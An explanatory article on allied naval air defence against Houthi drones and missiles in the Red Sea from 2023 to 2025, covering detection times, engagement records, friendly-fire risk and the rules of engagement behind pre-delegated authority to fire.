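# Pre-delegated Naval Air Defence in the Red Sea Campaign, 2023 to 2025

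## What was the Red Sea air defence campaign?

The Red Sea air defence campaign was the effort by US and allied warships, from October 2023 to May 2025, to shoot down the drones and missiles that the Houthis launched from Yemen at Israel, merchant ships and the warships themselves. The Houthis are an Iranian-backed armed movement that has held the Yemeni capital, Sanaa, and most of Yemen's Red Sea coast since 2014. That coast runs south to the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait between the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, which every ship using the Suez Canal to travel between Asia and Europe must pass through. Crews usually had seconds or minutes to decide whether to fire, and captains did not have to ask anyone first. In December 2024 one of the warships, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy fighter.

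### The course of the campaign

The shooting began on 19 October 2023, twelve days after the Hamas attack on Israel that started the Gaza war. The destroyer USS Carney shot down a salvo from Yemen while in the northern Red Sea. *US Navy destroyer in Red Sea shoots down cruise missiles* (Martinez, 2023) reported the Pentagon's first count of three land-attack cruise missiles and about eight drones; later accounts raised the figures to four and fifteen. In the preliminary US view, the weapons were potentially headed for Israel and were not aimed at Carney.

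The Houthis next targeted merchant ships. On 19 November they seized the Galaxy Leader, which had Israeli links, and held its crew of 25 until January 2025. They declared Israeli-linked shipping a target, then added American and British ships, including warships. In practice they also fired on vessels with no tie to Israel.

The Houthis' weapons changed along with their targets. In an interview with Fabey in *US Navy officials note Houthi ability to adapt tactics*, Captain Marvin Scott, who commanded the air group on the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower, described a progression from simple drones to missiles to attempts at coordinated attack. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who led the same carrier's strike group, recalled that the Houthis were not firing ballistic missiles at merchant ships when his group arrived, but started soon afterwards. The UK government's *Joint statement condemning Houthi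 attacks against commercial shipping in the Red Sea* (2024) calls the firing of these missiles at merchant ships a "historic first use".

From 12 January 2024 the United States and Britain also bombed Houthi targets in Yemen, but the ships offshore still had to deal with whatever the Houthis launched. The Houthi campaign peaked that year, according to Naval News' *Red Sea Crisis Reinforced Need to be Ready at Sea*. A ceasefire in Gaza brought a pause in January 2025. On 15 March the United States began a heavier bombing campaign, Operation Rough Rider, and on 6 May President Trump announced a truce that Oman had brokered. The truce covered American ships, and the Houthis attacked other countries' vessels that summer. By one count, they attacked 178 vessels over two years, sank four and killed nine sailors.

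The Houthis stopped firing on shipping when the Gaza peace plan took effect in October 2025 and began again in July 2026 under a declared embargo on Saudi Arabia. By late August they had claimed attacks on nine ships. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026) lists four of those attacks that authorities, a shipping company or a ship's master confirmed. A Houthi official said in September 2026 that the group would still not attack American vessels, according to ABC News' *Houthis say they won't attack US vessels in Red Sea* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Tit-for-Tat Escalates* reports Saudi-led strikes on Houthi targets and Houthi threats against Jeddah and other Saudi ports.

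### Three weapons

According to TWZ's *The Anti-Ship Missile Arsenal Houthis Are Firing Into The Red Sea* (2024), the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, listed six types of anti-ship ballistic missile and six types of anti-ship cruise missile in the Houthi arsenal. Drones were a third kind of airborne threat. The Houthis also used explosive boats and undersea drones, which air defence does not cover.

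A one-way attack drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and crashes into its target. Propeller types fly at roughly 200 km/h, about as fast as a light aircraft, and at whatever height the operator has programmed, from just above the water to a few thousand metres. The Houthis' Samad-3, one of which killed a civilian in Tel Aviv in July 2024, has a range of about 1,800 km. The low speed gives a ship's crew more time to react, but it also makes the drone hard to recognise. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) quotes a serving officer who said he would know a missile at once by its speed and its origin in Yemen, whereas drones "just act like airplanes".

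Anti-ship cruise missiles are jet-powered and fly low and fast. *Securing the Red Sea*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the Houthis' Al-Mandeb 2 as an apparent close copy of the Chinese C-802. EDR Magazine's *Houthi maritime strike capabilities* lists the C-802 with a range of 120 km, a 165 kg warhead and a top speed of around 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. The missile cruises 20 to 30 metres above the sea and drops to between 5 and 7 metres for the final approach. Because radar waves travel nearly straight while the earth curves away beneath them, a ship's own radar cannot detect a missile that low until it is about 30 km away, depending on the height of the antenna. The missile covers that distance in about 100 seconds.

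An anti-ship ballistic missile is a rocket that burns briefly, coasts up in an arc and falls on the ship. The most sophisticated Houthi type, at least in theory, is the Asef, to which RUSI attributes a range of 400 km, a 500 kg warhead and an optical seeker for the last part of the flight. Public figures for its speed are scarce, but basic mechanics gives an estimate. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the earth, the minimum launch speed needed to cover a distance *R* is √(*gR*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. For 400 km, that is almost 2 km per second, with a peak height of 100 km and a flight of under five minutes. These numbers are rough, because a real missile loses speed to the air and may fly a flatter path. They fit the remark by Azman, a writer for the defence site TurDef, that short-range ballistic missiles can reach hypersonic speed, more than five times the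 speed of sound. Radar can detect a missile that high from much further away than a sea-skimmer, but the crew then has to hit something that is falling steeply and very fast.

### The ships and who commanded them

The US Navy did most of the shooting, with destroyers such as Carney, USS Gravely and USS Laboon. Fabey's *In Red Sea, US Navy battles missiles, unmanned threats, and misinformation campaign* reports that Laboon was the first US Navy ship to engage a ballistic missile in combat. Carrier strike groups joined the destroyers, each consisting of an aircraft carrier, its aircraft and its escorts. One escort, usually a cruiser, runs air defence for the whole group. Eisenhower's group was there in the first half of 2024, and USS Harry S. Truman's group, with Gettysburg as its cruiser, was there at the end of the year. The carriers mattered for identification because they put many friendly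 jets in the air nearby.

On 18 December 2023 the United States set up Operation Prosperity Guardian to protect merchant traffic. It came under Task Force 153, which covers the Red Sea for the Combined Maritime Forces, a 39-member naval partnership led by the US Navy. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Ryder Gives More Detail on How Operation Prosperity Guardian Will Work*, the Pentagon's spokesman called it a defensive coalition and compared it to a highway patrol. More than 20 nations signed on within days, though some sent staff officers but no ships. Naval News' *International coalition builds deterrence capacity against Red Sea shipping threat* (2023) names eleven participants besides the United States, including Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Greece and Bahrain, and notes that others stayed anonymous.

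The European Union started its own escort mission, Operation Aspides, on 19 February 2024, and has since extended it to February 2027. Warships from India, Pakistan, China and Egypt, among others, stayed under purely national command. A merchant captain in the southern Red Sea could therefore have several warships within radio range, each under a different authority and with different orders about when to shoot.

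### One engagement, step by step

The crew of a US warship directs the fight from the combat information center, a dim room full of screens where the watch combines sensor reports and orders weapons to fire. According to Ziezulewicz, who relies largely on anonymous serving and retired officers, 10 to 20 sailors work there at a time under a tactical action officer, who leads the watch and may have the captain's authority to fire. Some sailors follow the air picture, others follow surface ships, submarines or the radio and radar signals that other craft give off, and someone talks to the aircraft. Everybody wears a headset, typically with one circuit in each ear. Aegis, the Navy's combat system, links the ship's radar, computers and missiles. A former destroyer commander complained that the systems go down regularly and that teams that have trained together for months rarely deploy intact.

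A destroyer's radar must first detect an approaching drone, and in the Red Sea many radar echoes don't come from real targets. Sand, heat and moisture in the air produce what sailors call "leaders", long lines on the screen that look like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots and then disappear. The same commander warned that operators dismiss this clutter so often that they could end up dismissing a real missile. Crews can adjust the radar for local atmospheric conditions, and the Navy also used radar specialists on shore to help ships reduce the clutter, according to Naval News.

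If the echo persists, Aegis opens a track, which is a numbered record of the object's position, height, course and speed, with a space for its identity. The ship shares the track with other ships and aircraft over Link 16, a radio data network. Cooperative Engagement Capability merges the raw radar measurements of several ships and aircraft into one set of tracks, so that a ship can follow an object that its own radar cannot detect. Both networks depend on every participant using the same track number for the same object.

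The crew then has to work out what the object is. The tactical action officer does a "hook and look", which means selecting the track on the screen and checking its speed, height, heading and point of origin for clues. The ship also sends a coded radio question, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The current encrypted form is Mode 5. A valid answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly jet with faulty equipment would fail to answer just as a Houthi drone would.

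The former commander gave Ziezulewicz an example of how this goes wrong. An unknown track flying towards the carrier at 10,000 feet and 340 knots would make him think of an F/A-18, the Navy's standard carrier fighter, and other systems on the ship would soon confirm it. But if a drone is at the same bearing and range, perhaps somewhat lower, the radar or the watch can swap the two tracks, so that each object carries the other's label. The watch must then look and interrogate again, which is hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard", he said, with fifteen aircraft plus missiles and drones. Ships must also agree with each other, and a participant on Link 16 can force an identity onto a track over another's objection. He was watching the campaign from a distance, so his account describes how such a watch fails in general and is not evidence about any particular ship.

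If the track meets the conditions in the ship's orders, the captain or the tactical action officer gives the order to fire and the watch assigns a weapon. For a distant target, the weapon is often the Standard Missile-2 (SM-2), a ship-launched anti-aircraft missile that can reach well over 100 km against high targets. It launches from a vertical cell in the deck and steers on guidance from Aegis for most of its flight. Most versions then home on radar energy that the ship reflects off the target. The ship also has Phalanx, a radar-guided gun with a useful range of a kilometre or two, for anything that gets through. Phalanx can fire automatically if the crew has set it to do so.

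Finally, the crew checks the result while the other tracks keep moving. The track they fired at may vanish, break into falling pieces, or keep coming, in which case they shoot again. Waiting to see what the first missile did saves ammunition but takes time, so against a fast weapon the crew may prefer to fire two missiles at once.

### Permission in advance

Pre-delegated authority is permission to open fire that governments and commanders grant in advance, so that the officer facing a threat does not have to ask a superior. A person still decides whether to shoot, and the permission has conditions, for instance that the ship is under attack or about to be. Navies want this because a captain whose radar first detects a cruise missile at 30 km has less than two minutes to respond, and an admiral on another ship would need part of that time just to understand the question. But whoever grants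 the permission weeks or months ahead can only judge which kinds of threat justify firing a missile, not whether the crew has correctly identified a particular radar track, and the permission still applies if they have misread it. Calling a superior would give one more person the chance to notice the mistake, though it is less clear how often that person would, since he or she may well be looking at the same wrong label, received over the same network.

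## How long did crews have to decide, and how often did they get it right?

A US crew in the Red Sea had roughly a minute and a half to deal with a low-flying cruise missile, one to two minutes for a ballistic missile and usually many minutes for a drone. Crews had only a small part of that time to decide whether to fire, between nine and 20 seconds by one captain's account. By January 2025 no Houthi weapon had hit a US warship. But crews could also err by firing at something harmless, and the Navy has not published how often its ships did so.

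### The time available

The distance at which an object rises above a ship's radar horizon depends on the height of the antenna, *h*₁, and the height of the object, *h*₂:

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

Here *d* is in kilometres and both heights are in metres. The constant 4.12 comes from the distance to the horizon, which is about √(2*Rh*) from a height *h* above a sphere of radius *R*. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little further than this, and engineers allow for the bending by using four thirds of the earth's true radius, or about 8,500 km. This gives a distance of 4.12√*h* km. The formula adds two such distances because the antenna and the object each have their own horizon. Unusual layers of hot or humid air can bend the waves more or less than this, so real distances in the Red Sea vary.

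For an antenna 15 metres above the water and a missile flying at 10 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√15 + √10), or about 29 km. A missile travelling at 280 metres per second covers that distance in 104 seconds. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of the Houthis' Al-Mandeb 2 at around 1,100 km/h, which would shorten the time to 95 seconds. Flying lower would also shorten it slightly.

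| Threat | Speed | Distance at first detection | Time to reach the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile at 10 m | 280 m/s | 29 km | 104 seconds |
| Cruise missile at 5 m | 280 m/s | 25 km | 90 seconds |
| Drone at 10 m | 56 m/s (200 km/h) | 29 km | almost 9 minutes |
| Drone at 100 m | 56 m/s (200 km/h) | 57 km | 17 minutes |
| Ballistic missile | about 1,300 m/s | roughly 80 to 160 km | 1 to 2 minutes |

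The figures for drones are upper limits set by the radar horizon. Because a drone is small, a radar may not pick it out from the background until well after it has crossed the horizon.

For the ballistic missile, distance is calculated from warning time rather than the reverse, because a missile that high is above the horizon for most of its flight. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, the text of a February 2024 CBS *60 Minutes* broadcast, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, gives the speed as about Mach 5, or 3,000 miles an hour. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said in the same programme that his crew detected such missiles one to two minutes out. Multiplying the speed by these times gives the distances in the table.

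Smith had only part of that time to decide, and he and Cooper both put the captain's share at nine to 15 seconds. Commander Jeremy Robertson, who commanded USS Carney, gave reporters a similar range when the ship came home in May 2024. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes him as saying the process took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. In that time the crew had to work out whether the missile was heading towards them and whether their weapons could reach it, then make sure nobody was on deck, where a launch could injure them. Robertson's figure is for ballistic missiles and is not an average for everything Carney shot at.

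The interceptor's flight takes up much of the remaining time. If the radar detects a ballistic missile 80 km away and the crew wants to destroy it no closer than 20 km, the missile will reach that limit in about 45 seconds. An interceptor averaging an illustrative 1 km per second needs 20 seconds to meet it there. That leaves 25 seconds before launch, and the radar needs some of that time to measure the missile's path. The captains' figures are about what one would expect from this estimate.

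The same arithmetic shows why a captain would not want to ask permission to shoot at a cruise missile. If the crew detects the missile at 29 km and fires after 20 seconds, the interceptor meets it about 18 km from the ship. If the crew takes another 20 seconds after each miss, a second interceptor meets the missile at about 10 km and a third at between 3 and 4 km. A one-minute radio call to an admiral before the first shot would leave time for only one interceptor, which would meet the missile at about 5 km. If it missed, the missile would reach the ship before the crew could finish another 20-second decision.

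A crew facing a drone 57 km away can spend a minute on the radio asking for permission to fire and lose little of its time to respond. Lack of time is therefore a strong reason to give permission in advance for missiles, but a much weaker one for drones, at least when the crew detects the drone early and has only one to deal with. The engagements below show how different the situation could be in practice.

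### Carney, 19 October 2023

Carney's crew thought they were having a routine day in the Red Sea until the Houthis fired the first salvo of their campaign northward. According to the U.S. Navy, the attack began at about 4 p.m. local time and lasted ten hours. A radar technician in his sleeping quarters heard the order to clear the open decks but did not know what it meant. He then heard missiles leaving the ship and the five-inch gun firing. A gunner's mate recalled that the crew had only trained for such an attack before.

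The Pentagon's first count fell short of the final 15 drones and four cruise missiles because the fight was longer and more complicated than the Navy had first said, as *Navy destroyer shot down missiles, drones over nine hours* (Slayton, 2023) reported two days afterwards. Nineteen targets in ten hours is an average of about one every half hour, but some may have arrived close together, and nobody on board could know when the last one had come.

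According to ClearanceJobs, Robertson told CBS News that the ship picked up the first attack drone 60 or 70 miles away. At 200 km/h, a drone needs about half an hour to fly that distance. If the ship's own radar detected it in normal atmospheric conditions, the horizon formula implies that the drone was at least 400 metres up. The captain therefore probably had far longer than 20 seconds to decide about his first target. But this was the first combat of the campaign, so he had no precedent to follow. The weapons were also apparently on their way to Israel, so they might have passed his ship without attacking it.

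### Gravely, 30 January 2024

*USS Gravely shoots down another Houthi missile over the Red Sea* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) reported the first official statement, a brief one from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. It said that the destroyer had shot down an anti-ship cruise missile without injuries or damage, and did not mention a close call. The other details came from unnamed officials, four of whom told CNN that the missile had come within a mile of the ship. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* adds that destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, and that this was the first time in the campaign that a ship had needed its Phalanx gun.

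At 1,100 km/h, a missile one nautical mile away is six seconds from impact. Phalanx destroyed it.

The reason the missile got so close is still not public. A senior defence official confirmed the distance to Military Times (2024) but would not explain why longer-range weapons had not stopped it, and denied that the Houthis had become more sophisticated. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, suggested that the missile may have flown so low that the ship detected it late. He also thought Gravely might have fired its five-inch gun and missed.

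Late detection alone could leave a ship with only its guns to stop a missile. If the crew in the earlier calculation detects the missile at 15 km instead of 29, and again needs 20 seconds for each decision, the first interceptor meets it at about 7 km. If that interceptor misses, the missile is less than 2 km away by the time the crew has made a second decision, and only guns can still stop it. But a faulty launcher, a failed interceptor or a watch that mistook the missile for clutter would produce the same result, and each would lead to a quite different judgement of how well the crew decided.

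### Stockdale, November 2024

In November 2024 the crew of USS Stockdale detected a Houthi drone late and shot it down with the destroyer's five-inch deck gun. Few details have been published and the date is uncertain, but it was probably 11 November, during the first of two large attacks on Stockdale that month. In that attack, in the Bab el-Mandeb, the Houthis sent at least eight drones, five anti-ship ballistic missiles and three anti-ship cruise missiles at Stockdale and USS Spruance, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy destroyers shoot down 8 drones and 8 missiles launched by Houthis*. At the end of the month Stockdale and USS O'Kane shot down another seven weapons while escorting three American merchant ships through the Gulf of Aden, as ABC News' *US Navy destroys Houthi missiles and drones targeting American ships* reports.

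The 5-inch gun is a sensible weapon against a drone. TWZ's *USS Carney's Red Sea Operations Highlight 5-inch Deck Gun's Anti-Air Capability* gives it a range of 13 nautical miles with standard ammunition, and its shells throw out fragments, so they don't need a direct hit. Robertson said that Carney's crew used the gun because some targets flew predictably enough and the ship could carry only a limited number of missiles.

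Late detection reduces the time to decide more for drones than for any other threat. A drone that the crew first notices 5 km away arrives in 90 seconds, no later than a cruise missile coming over the horizon. The crew no longer has the quarter of an hour shown in the table, so it can't be argued that there was time to call someone. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026) describes an extreme example from June 2025, after the Red Sea campaign had ended, when USS Thomas Hudner was defending Israel. A missile from Hudner hit a drone less than a mile away. A second drone appeared behind the first only after that hit, and it was already too close for missiles. The ship's five-inch gun hit it with the third shot, a few hundred feet from the ship.

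### Why drones are harder to judge than missiles

A crew can usually recognise a missile by its movement alone. No friendly aircraft climbs out of Yemen at five times the speed of sound, and hardly any has reason to fly at a destroyer at 1,000 km/h, ten metres above the waves. Drones are harder to identify because they fly at speeds and heights that ordinary aircraft also use. A Navy helicopter travels at about the same speed as a drone, and a carrier jet slowing to land, at around 250 km/h, isn't much faster. A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that drones behave like aeroplanes and described the result as a set of "gray zone contacts".

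Crews could correctly identify a Houthi drone and still not know its purpose. In November 2023, Thomas Hudner's captain shot one down because it had come so close, although the Pentagon assessed that his ship was not its target. *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time* (Correll, 2023) describes a similar case on 13 December, when Mason was answering reports of an attack on a tanker and shot down a drone heading in its direction. The official who called the shot self-defence did not say whether Mason was the target. Other drones carried cameras or sensors. Rear Admiral Miguez of the Eisenhower strike group told *60 Minutes* that his ships would detect a drone and then a missile would follow five or ten minutes later. His staff concluded that the Houthis were using these drones to aim, so a crew that waited for one to do something hostile risked giving them time to fire a missile.

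And some drones were American. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired at one by mistake.

The false radar echoes called leaders make the problem worse. They appear to move at 780 knots, or about 400 metres per second, which is faster than the Houthis' cruise missiles. A real object at that speed would cross the 29 km from the horizon in 72 seconds, so the watch has about a minute to dismiss the echo or shoot at it. Operators waste missiles and attention if they take every leader seriously, but if they get used to dismissing them, they may ignore a real missile.

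If the system swaps the tracks of a returning fighter and a drone, the crew has a reason to shoot at the fighter and a reason to leave the drone alone. The crew may not have time to check every track again. If each check takes ten seconds (an assumed figure), checking 15 aircraft and five drones takes 200 seconds, about twice as long as a cruise missile takes to reach the ship from the horizon. The crew can shorten this by dividing the work.

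For months, crews had to stay ready to decide within a few seconds, even through long stretches in which nothing happened. The serving officer said the strain lasted from the moment a ship entered the area until it left. Robertson described days with no activity, days when the Houthis launched something that never reached the Red Sea, and days like 19 October.

### The record

Carney has the best-documented total for a single ship. The Navy credits it with 51 engagements on its deployment, against land-attack cruise missiles, anti-ship ballistic missiles and drones. ClearanceJobs reports 45 shot down out of 50, the closest thing to a published success rate for any ship. That figure is hard to interpret because the outlet was summarising another outlet's interview, and the missing five could be misses, weapons that fell into the sea on their own or targets that another ship engaged.

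For the fleet as a whole, the numbers grew quickly. By mid-February 2024 the Navy had shot down more than 95 drones and missiles, according to *60 Minutes*, and had fired about 100 Standard missiles, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*. By December 2024 the Houthis had made more than 200 attempts to hit US Navy forces. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who headed the Navy's surface forces, gave the first breakdown by weapon, which Ziezulewicz (2025), in *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*, sets out:

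- 120 SM-2 missiles
- 80 SM-6 missiles, a newer type that can also intercept ballistic missiles in the last part of their flight
- 20 missiles of two other types combined, the short-to-medium-range Evolved Sea Sparrow and the SM-3, which hits ballistic missiles in space
- 160 shells from five-inch guns

The SM-3s on the list were probably fired at Iranian missiles heading for Israel in April 2024, not at Houthi targets. The list also omits weapons fired by aircraft. TWZ reports that the Eisenhower group's aircraft alone fired 60 air-to-air missiles.

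The number of engagements is less certain than the number of rounds. Ziezulewicz reports that US ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles by then. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports that ships fired 220 missiles and 160 shells over 380 separate engagements. But 220 and 160 add up to exactly 380, so somebody seems to have mistaken a count of rounds for a count of engagements. The figure also doesn't fit McLane's remark that the Navy was using about two rounds for each incoming missile. At that rate, 380 rounds would account for about 190 targets. Aircraft and electronic jamming may have dealt with many of the rest of Ziezulewicz's 400, or the two totals may count different things.

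McLane said captains were not worrying about the cost of a missile, "nor should they be", although an SM-2 costs around $2 million and an SM-6 around $4 million. If he was right, cost did not make them hesitate. Robertson's remark about the gun suggests that the number of missiles on board was a more practical limit.

The Houthis had struck no US warship by January 2025, but they did hit merchant ships. On 26 January 2024 a ballistic missile struck the tanker Marlin Luanda, and Carney supplied foam that helped to put out the fire, according to the U.S. Navy. Another ballistic missile hit a Greek-operated tanker on 18 May. Some of the merchant ships that the Houthis hit or sank were beyond the range of any warship's missiles, so not every loss was a naval failure. Even so, the warships' record alone does not show how well the whole defence worked.

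### What nobody can compute from it

If the 200 attempts on Navy forces were independent and equally dangerous, each with a chance *p* of hitting, the probability of no hits would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.5 per cent. So 200 attempts without a hit are compatible with a risk as high as about one hit in 67 attempts, and at that rate the next 200 would have a 95 per cent chance of including a hit. The attempts were neither independent nor alike, and some would have missed without any defence. Even so, the record is consistent with the view of the former destroyer commander, who told Ziezulewicz that there was "a lot of luck involved". It is also consistent with the view of Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer quoted in the same article, that crews were by and large handling their engagements correctly.

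Houthi claims do not help fill the gap. The group claimed to have struck and sunk the carrier Eisenhower, but CBS News reported that the ship was afloat in the United States. In January 2025 the group claimed that a nine-hour attack had driven USS Harry S. Truman out of the Red Sea. Central Command did not comment, but published photographs of the carrier at sea. No independent source has confirmed a hit on an American warship. But Central Command's statement on Gravely, though accurate, left out the most important fact about the engagement, so the American account may also omit near misses.

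The larger gap in the public record concerns unnecessary shots. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, the Navy's director of surface warfare, said in May 2024 that crews "have to get it right every single time" (Vergun 2024, *Admiral*). That includes holding fire when an object is friendly or harmless, such as a flock of birds or a civilian aircraft. A missile fired at empty sky is counted in the munitions total like any other, and it could be counted among the engagements too. The chance of shooting at a friend depends on how often crews had to judge friendly or harmless objects, including the times they correctly held fire, and no such count is public. The error rate therefore can't be calculated by dividing the one American jet that Gettysburg destroyed by the more than 400 engagements, which would give about a quarter of one per cent.

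The Navy could probably make one. McLane said that ships now send terabytes of data ashore after an engagement and that analysts reconstruct what happened within about 48 hours, compared with some 40 days for the first engagement in the Red Sea. Analysts who can tell a crew which button it should have pressed can presumably also identify shots fired when no target was there. The mistaken shots that have become public were fired at allied drones or crewed aircraft, so other people were bound to notice them.

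## Who could order a ship to open fire?

The captain of a US warship in the Red Sea could order it to fire at an incoming missile or drone without asking anyone. The tactical action officer could give the same order if the captain had authorised it. The term "pre-delegated authority" loosely covers the four permissions that allowed this, which come from different people and protect different things.

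| Permission | Who gives it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Unit self-defence | Nobody; it comes with command of the ship | Firing at a threat to the ship or to US forces nearby |
| Defence of foreign merchant ships | The president or the secretary of defence | Firing at a threat to the foreign ships they have designated |
| Advance release of weapons | The admiral commanding the strike group | Firing without first asking the admiral |
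| Delegation on board | The captain | Letting the tactical action officer fire for the captain |

One shot could depend on several of these permissions. For example, a tactical action officer might fire at a missile heading for a Danish container ship while the captain is asleep. He would need permission from the president or the secretary of defence to protect that ship, from the admiral to shoot without checking first, and from his captain to give the order. If the missile were heading for his own ship, he would need only the captain's permission.

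### Defending the ship

The main American text is the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005 for US forces operating abroad. Much of it is secret, and the copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released has many passages blacked out. According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, the 2005 text was still current 15 years later.

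Under these rules, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units. "Inherent" means that no superior has to grant the right and none can withdraw it. An admiral can forbid a weapon or tactic in carrying out a mission, but the *Rules of Engagement* chapter explains that such limits do not affect unit self-defence. "Obligation" means that a captain who lets a missile hit his ship while he waits for permission has failed in his duty. The right also covers the defence of other US forces nearby, so a cruiser's captain can shoot at a missile heading for the carrier. The right belongs to the commander, who may restrict the crew's freedom to fire in their own defence.

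A hostile act or hostile intent can trigger the right of self-defence. A hostile act is "an attack or other use of force against the United States, US forces", or other people and property that the government has designated. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of them. Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of it, that would directly prevent US forces from doing their job.

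A cruise missile flying at a destroyer is clearly a hostile act. A drone flying towards it may be one too, but the drone may also be watching the ship, passing by, or American. If the captain doesn't know which, he has to predict what it will do. Under the rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so he need not wait for the drone to dive. He has to weigh all the facts known to US forces at the time. People at any level may make this assessment, including a junior officer on the night watch.

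The words "known at the time" make the right to shoot depend on what the crew had reason to believe, even if the object turns out to be something else. A captain who destroys a friendly jet in the reasonable belief that it is a missile has therefore made a terrible error, but arguably one within his authority. Whether the belief was reasonable is a separate question. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators compared the Gettysburg captain's decision with all the information available to him and found it wrong.

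Self-defence has other conditions, but they restrict air defence very little. When time permits, a commander should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw, but a missile has nobody on board to warn. Force should not exceed what a decisive response requires, and a decisive response to a missile in flight usually requires destroying it.

### What is still secret

The blacked-out passages include those a watch officer would most want to read. The chapters on sea and air operations instruct commanders to judge hostile intent from intelligence, the political and military situation and what their technology can detect, and include a warning that no list of actions will settle every case. The Department of Defense has removed nearly all the examples that follow. One is cut off after the words "Missile capable aircraft may display hostile intent when". The department also removed the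 conditions under which an area air defence commander, who runs air defence for a whole region, may direct an engagement.

The list of things to consider before shooting at an airborne object in self-defence did survive. It includes:

- the difficulty of identifying the object by eye or electronically
- the presence of civilian aircraft
- the chance that a pilot is defecting, lost or in distress
- the chance that hijackers control the aircraft
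- whether the object is an aircraft or a drone

US forces should identify an unknown object by any means they have, including radio calls, flight plans and electronic interrogation, and should send a fighter to look at it where feasible. This advice suits a slow object much better than a cruise missile 29 km away. A fighter flying at 250 metres per second needs more than three minutes to cover 50 km. A drone may take a quarter of an hour to arrive, but the cruise missile would arrive in half the time the fighter needs.

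Captains also had to follow more than the standing rules. Commander Kathy Paradis, the legal adviser to the Eisenhower strike group, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Interoperability Lessons from the Red Sea* (2026) that she trained the ships' crews on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, the Geneva Conventions, the standing rules, extra guidance from higher headquarters and the admiral's own intent. The extra guidance and Central Command's regional rules are not public. They would show, for instance, whether a captain could treat any drone from Yemen as hostile once it came within a certain distance.

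Paradis spent most of the training on what hostile intent and an imminent threat look like, because operators had to judge both quickly. One problem that came up was how an uncrewed aircraft shows intent. A pilot can answer a radio call or turn away when another aircraft approaches, but a drone on a programmed course will do neither, whether it carries a warhead or a camera.

She also found that the armed services disagreed about basic terms. The Navy may treat ships hundreds of miles apart as one "unit", while officers from other services, who are used to fighting at closer quarters, may not. The definition matters because the rules let a commander defend the whole unit. If a distant destroyer is under attack and the nearest help is an aircraft from another service, both services need to agree in time that the aircraft's crew may shoot.

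A government can simplify the legal question by declaring an enemy force hostile. US forces may then attack its members and weapons without waiting for a hostile act or evidence of hostile intent. It is not publicly known whether the United States declared the Houthis hostile during the defensive phase of the campaign. Paradis's emphasis on intent suggests that her crews were mostly judging behaviour. Even with a declaration, a crew would still have had to work out whether a track was a Houthi drone or a returning jet.

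### Defending other people's ships

Most of the merchant ships that needed protection were foreign, and a warship captain's inherent right of self-defence does not cover them. On the high seas, the country where a civilian ship is registered is mainly responsible for protecting it. Under the standing rules, US forces may defend foreign people and property (collective self-defence) only if the president or the secretary of defence authorises it.

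The rules contain guidance for defending American merchant ships in an emergency, when a captain has no time to consult higher authority or his communications have failed. He should determine whether hostile intent exists and exactly where the incident is taking place, and, when appropriate, ask the foreign force why it is acting. Afterwards he must tell the secretary of defence as soon as practicable. These steps seem designed for situations like a gunboat stopping a freighter. The Department of Defense blacked out some paragraphs of the rules, including the one that sets out most of the captain's authority.

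An attack at the end of December 2023 led US forces to act in both collective and unit self-defence within a few hours. *U.S. forces kill Houthi rebels attacking Maersk container ship in Red Sea* (Santana, 2023) reports that a Danish-owned container ship called for help after a missile hit it. Two US destroyers responded and shot down two anti-ship ballistic missiles fired towards the ship. Unless the destroyers were also in danger, their captains needed permission from Washington to defend the container ship. Hours later, four Houthi boats fired at the container ship and tried to board it. When two US helicopters arrived, the boats fired on them, and the helicopters sank three of the boats. Once the Houthis had shot at the helicopters, the crews could fire back in their own defence, regardless of who owned the container ship.

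Nobody could have requested permission to defend each merchant ship separately. Vice Admiral Cooper told Santana that 1,200 of them had passed through the area since Operation Prosperity Guardian began less than two weeks earlier, or roughly a hundred a day. Five American, British and French warships were patrolling there. If the Navy was following its own rules, the president or the secretary must therefore have approved the defence of merchant shipping in advance and in general terms. The order is not public, so we don't know whether it covered ships of every flag.

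In practice a crew may not be able to tell which permission it is using. If a destroyer is escorting a tanker 5 km away and its radar detects a ballistic missile at 80 km, the two ships are at most about 3.6 degrees apart as seen from the missile. Until the radar has measured the missile's path accurately, it could be heading for either ship. The captain can reasonably treat it as a threat to his own ship, and he may have fired by the time he learns that it is heading for the tanker.

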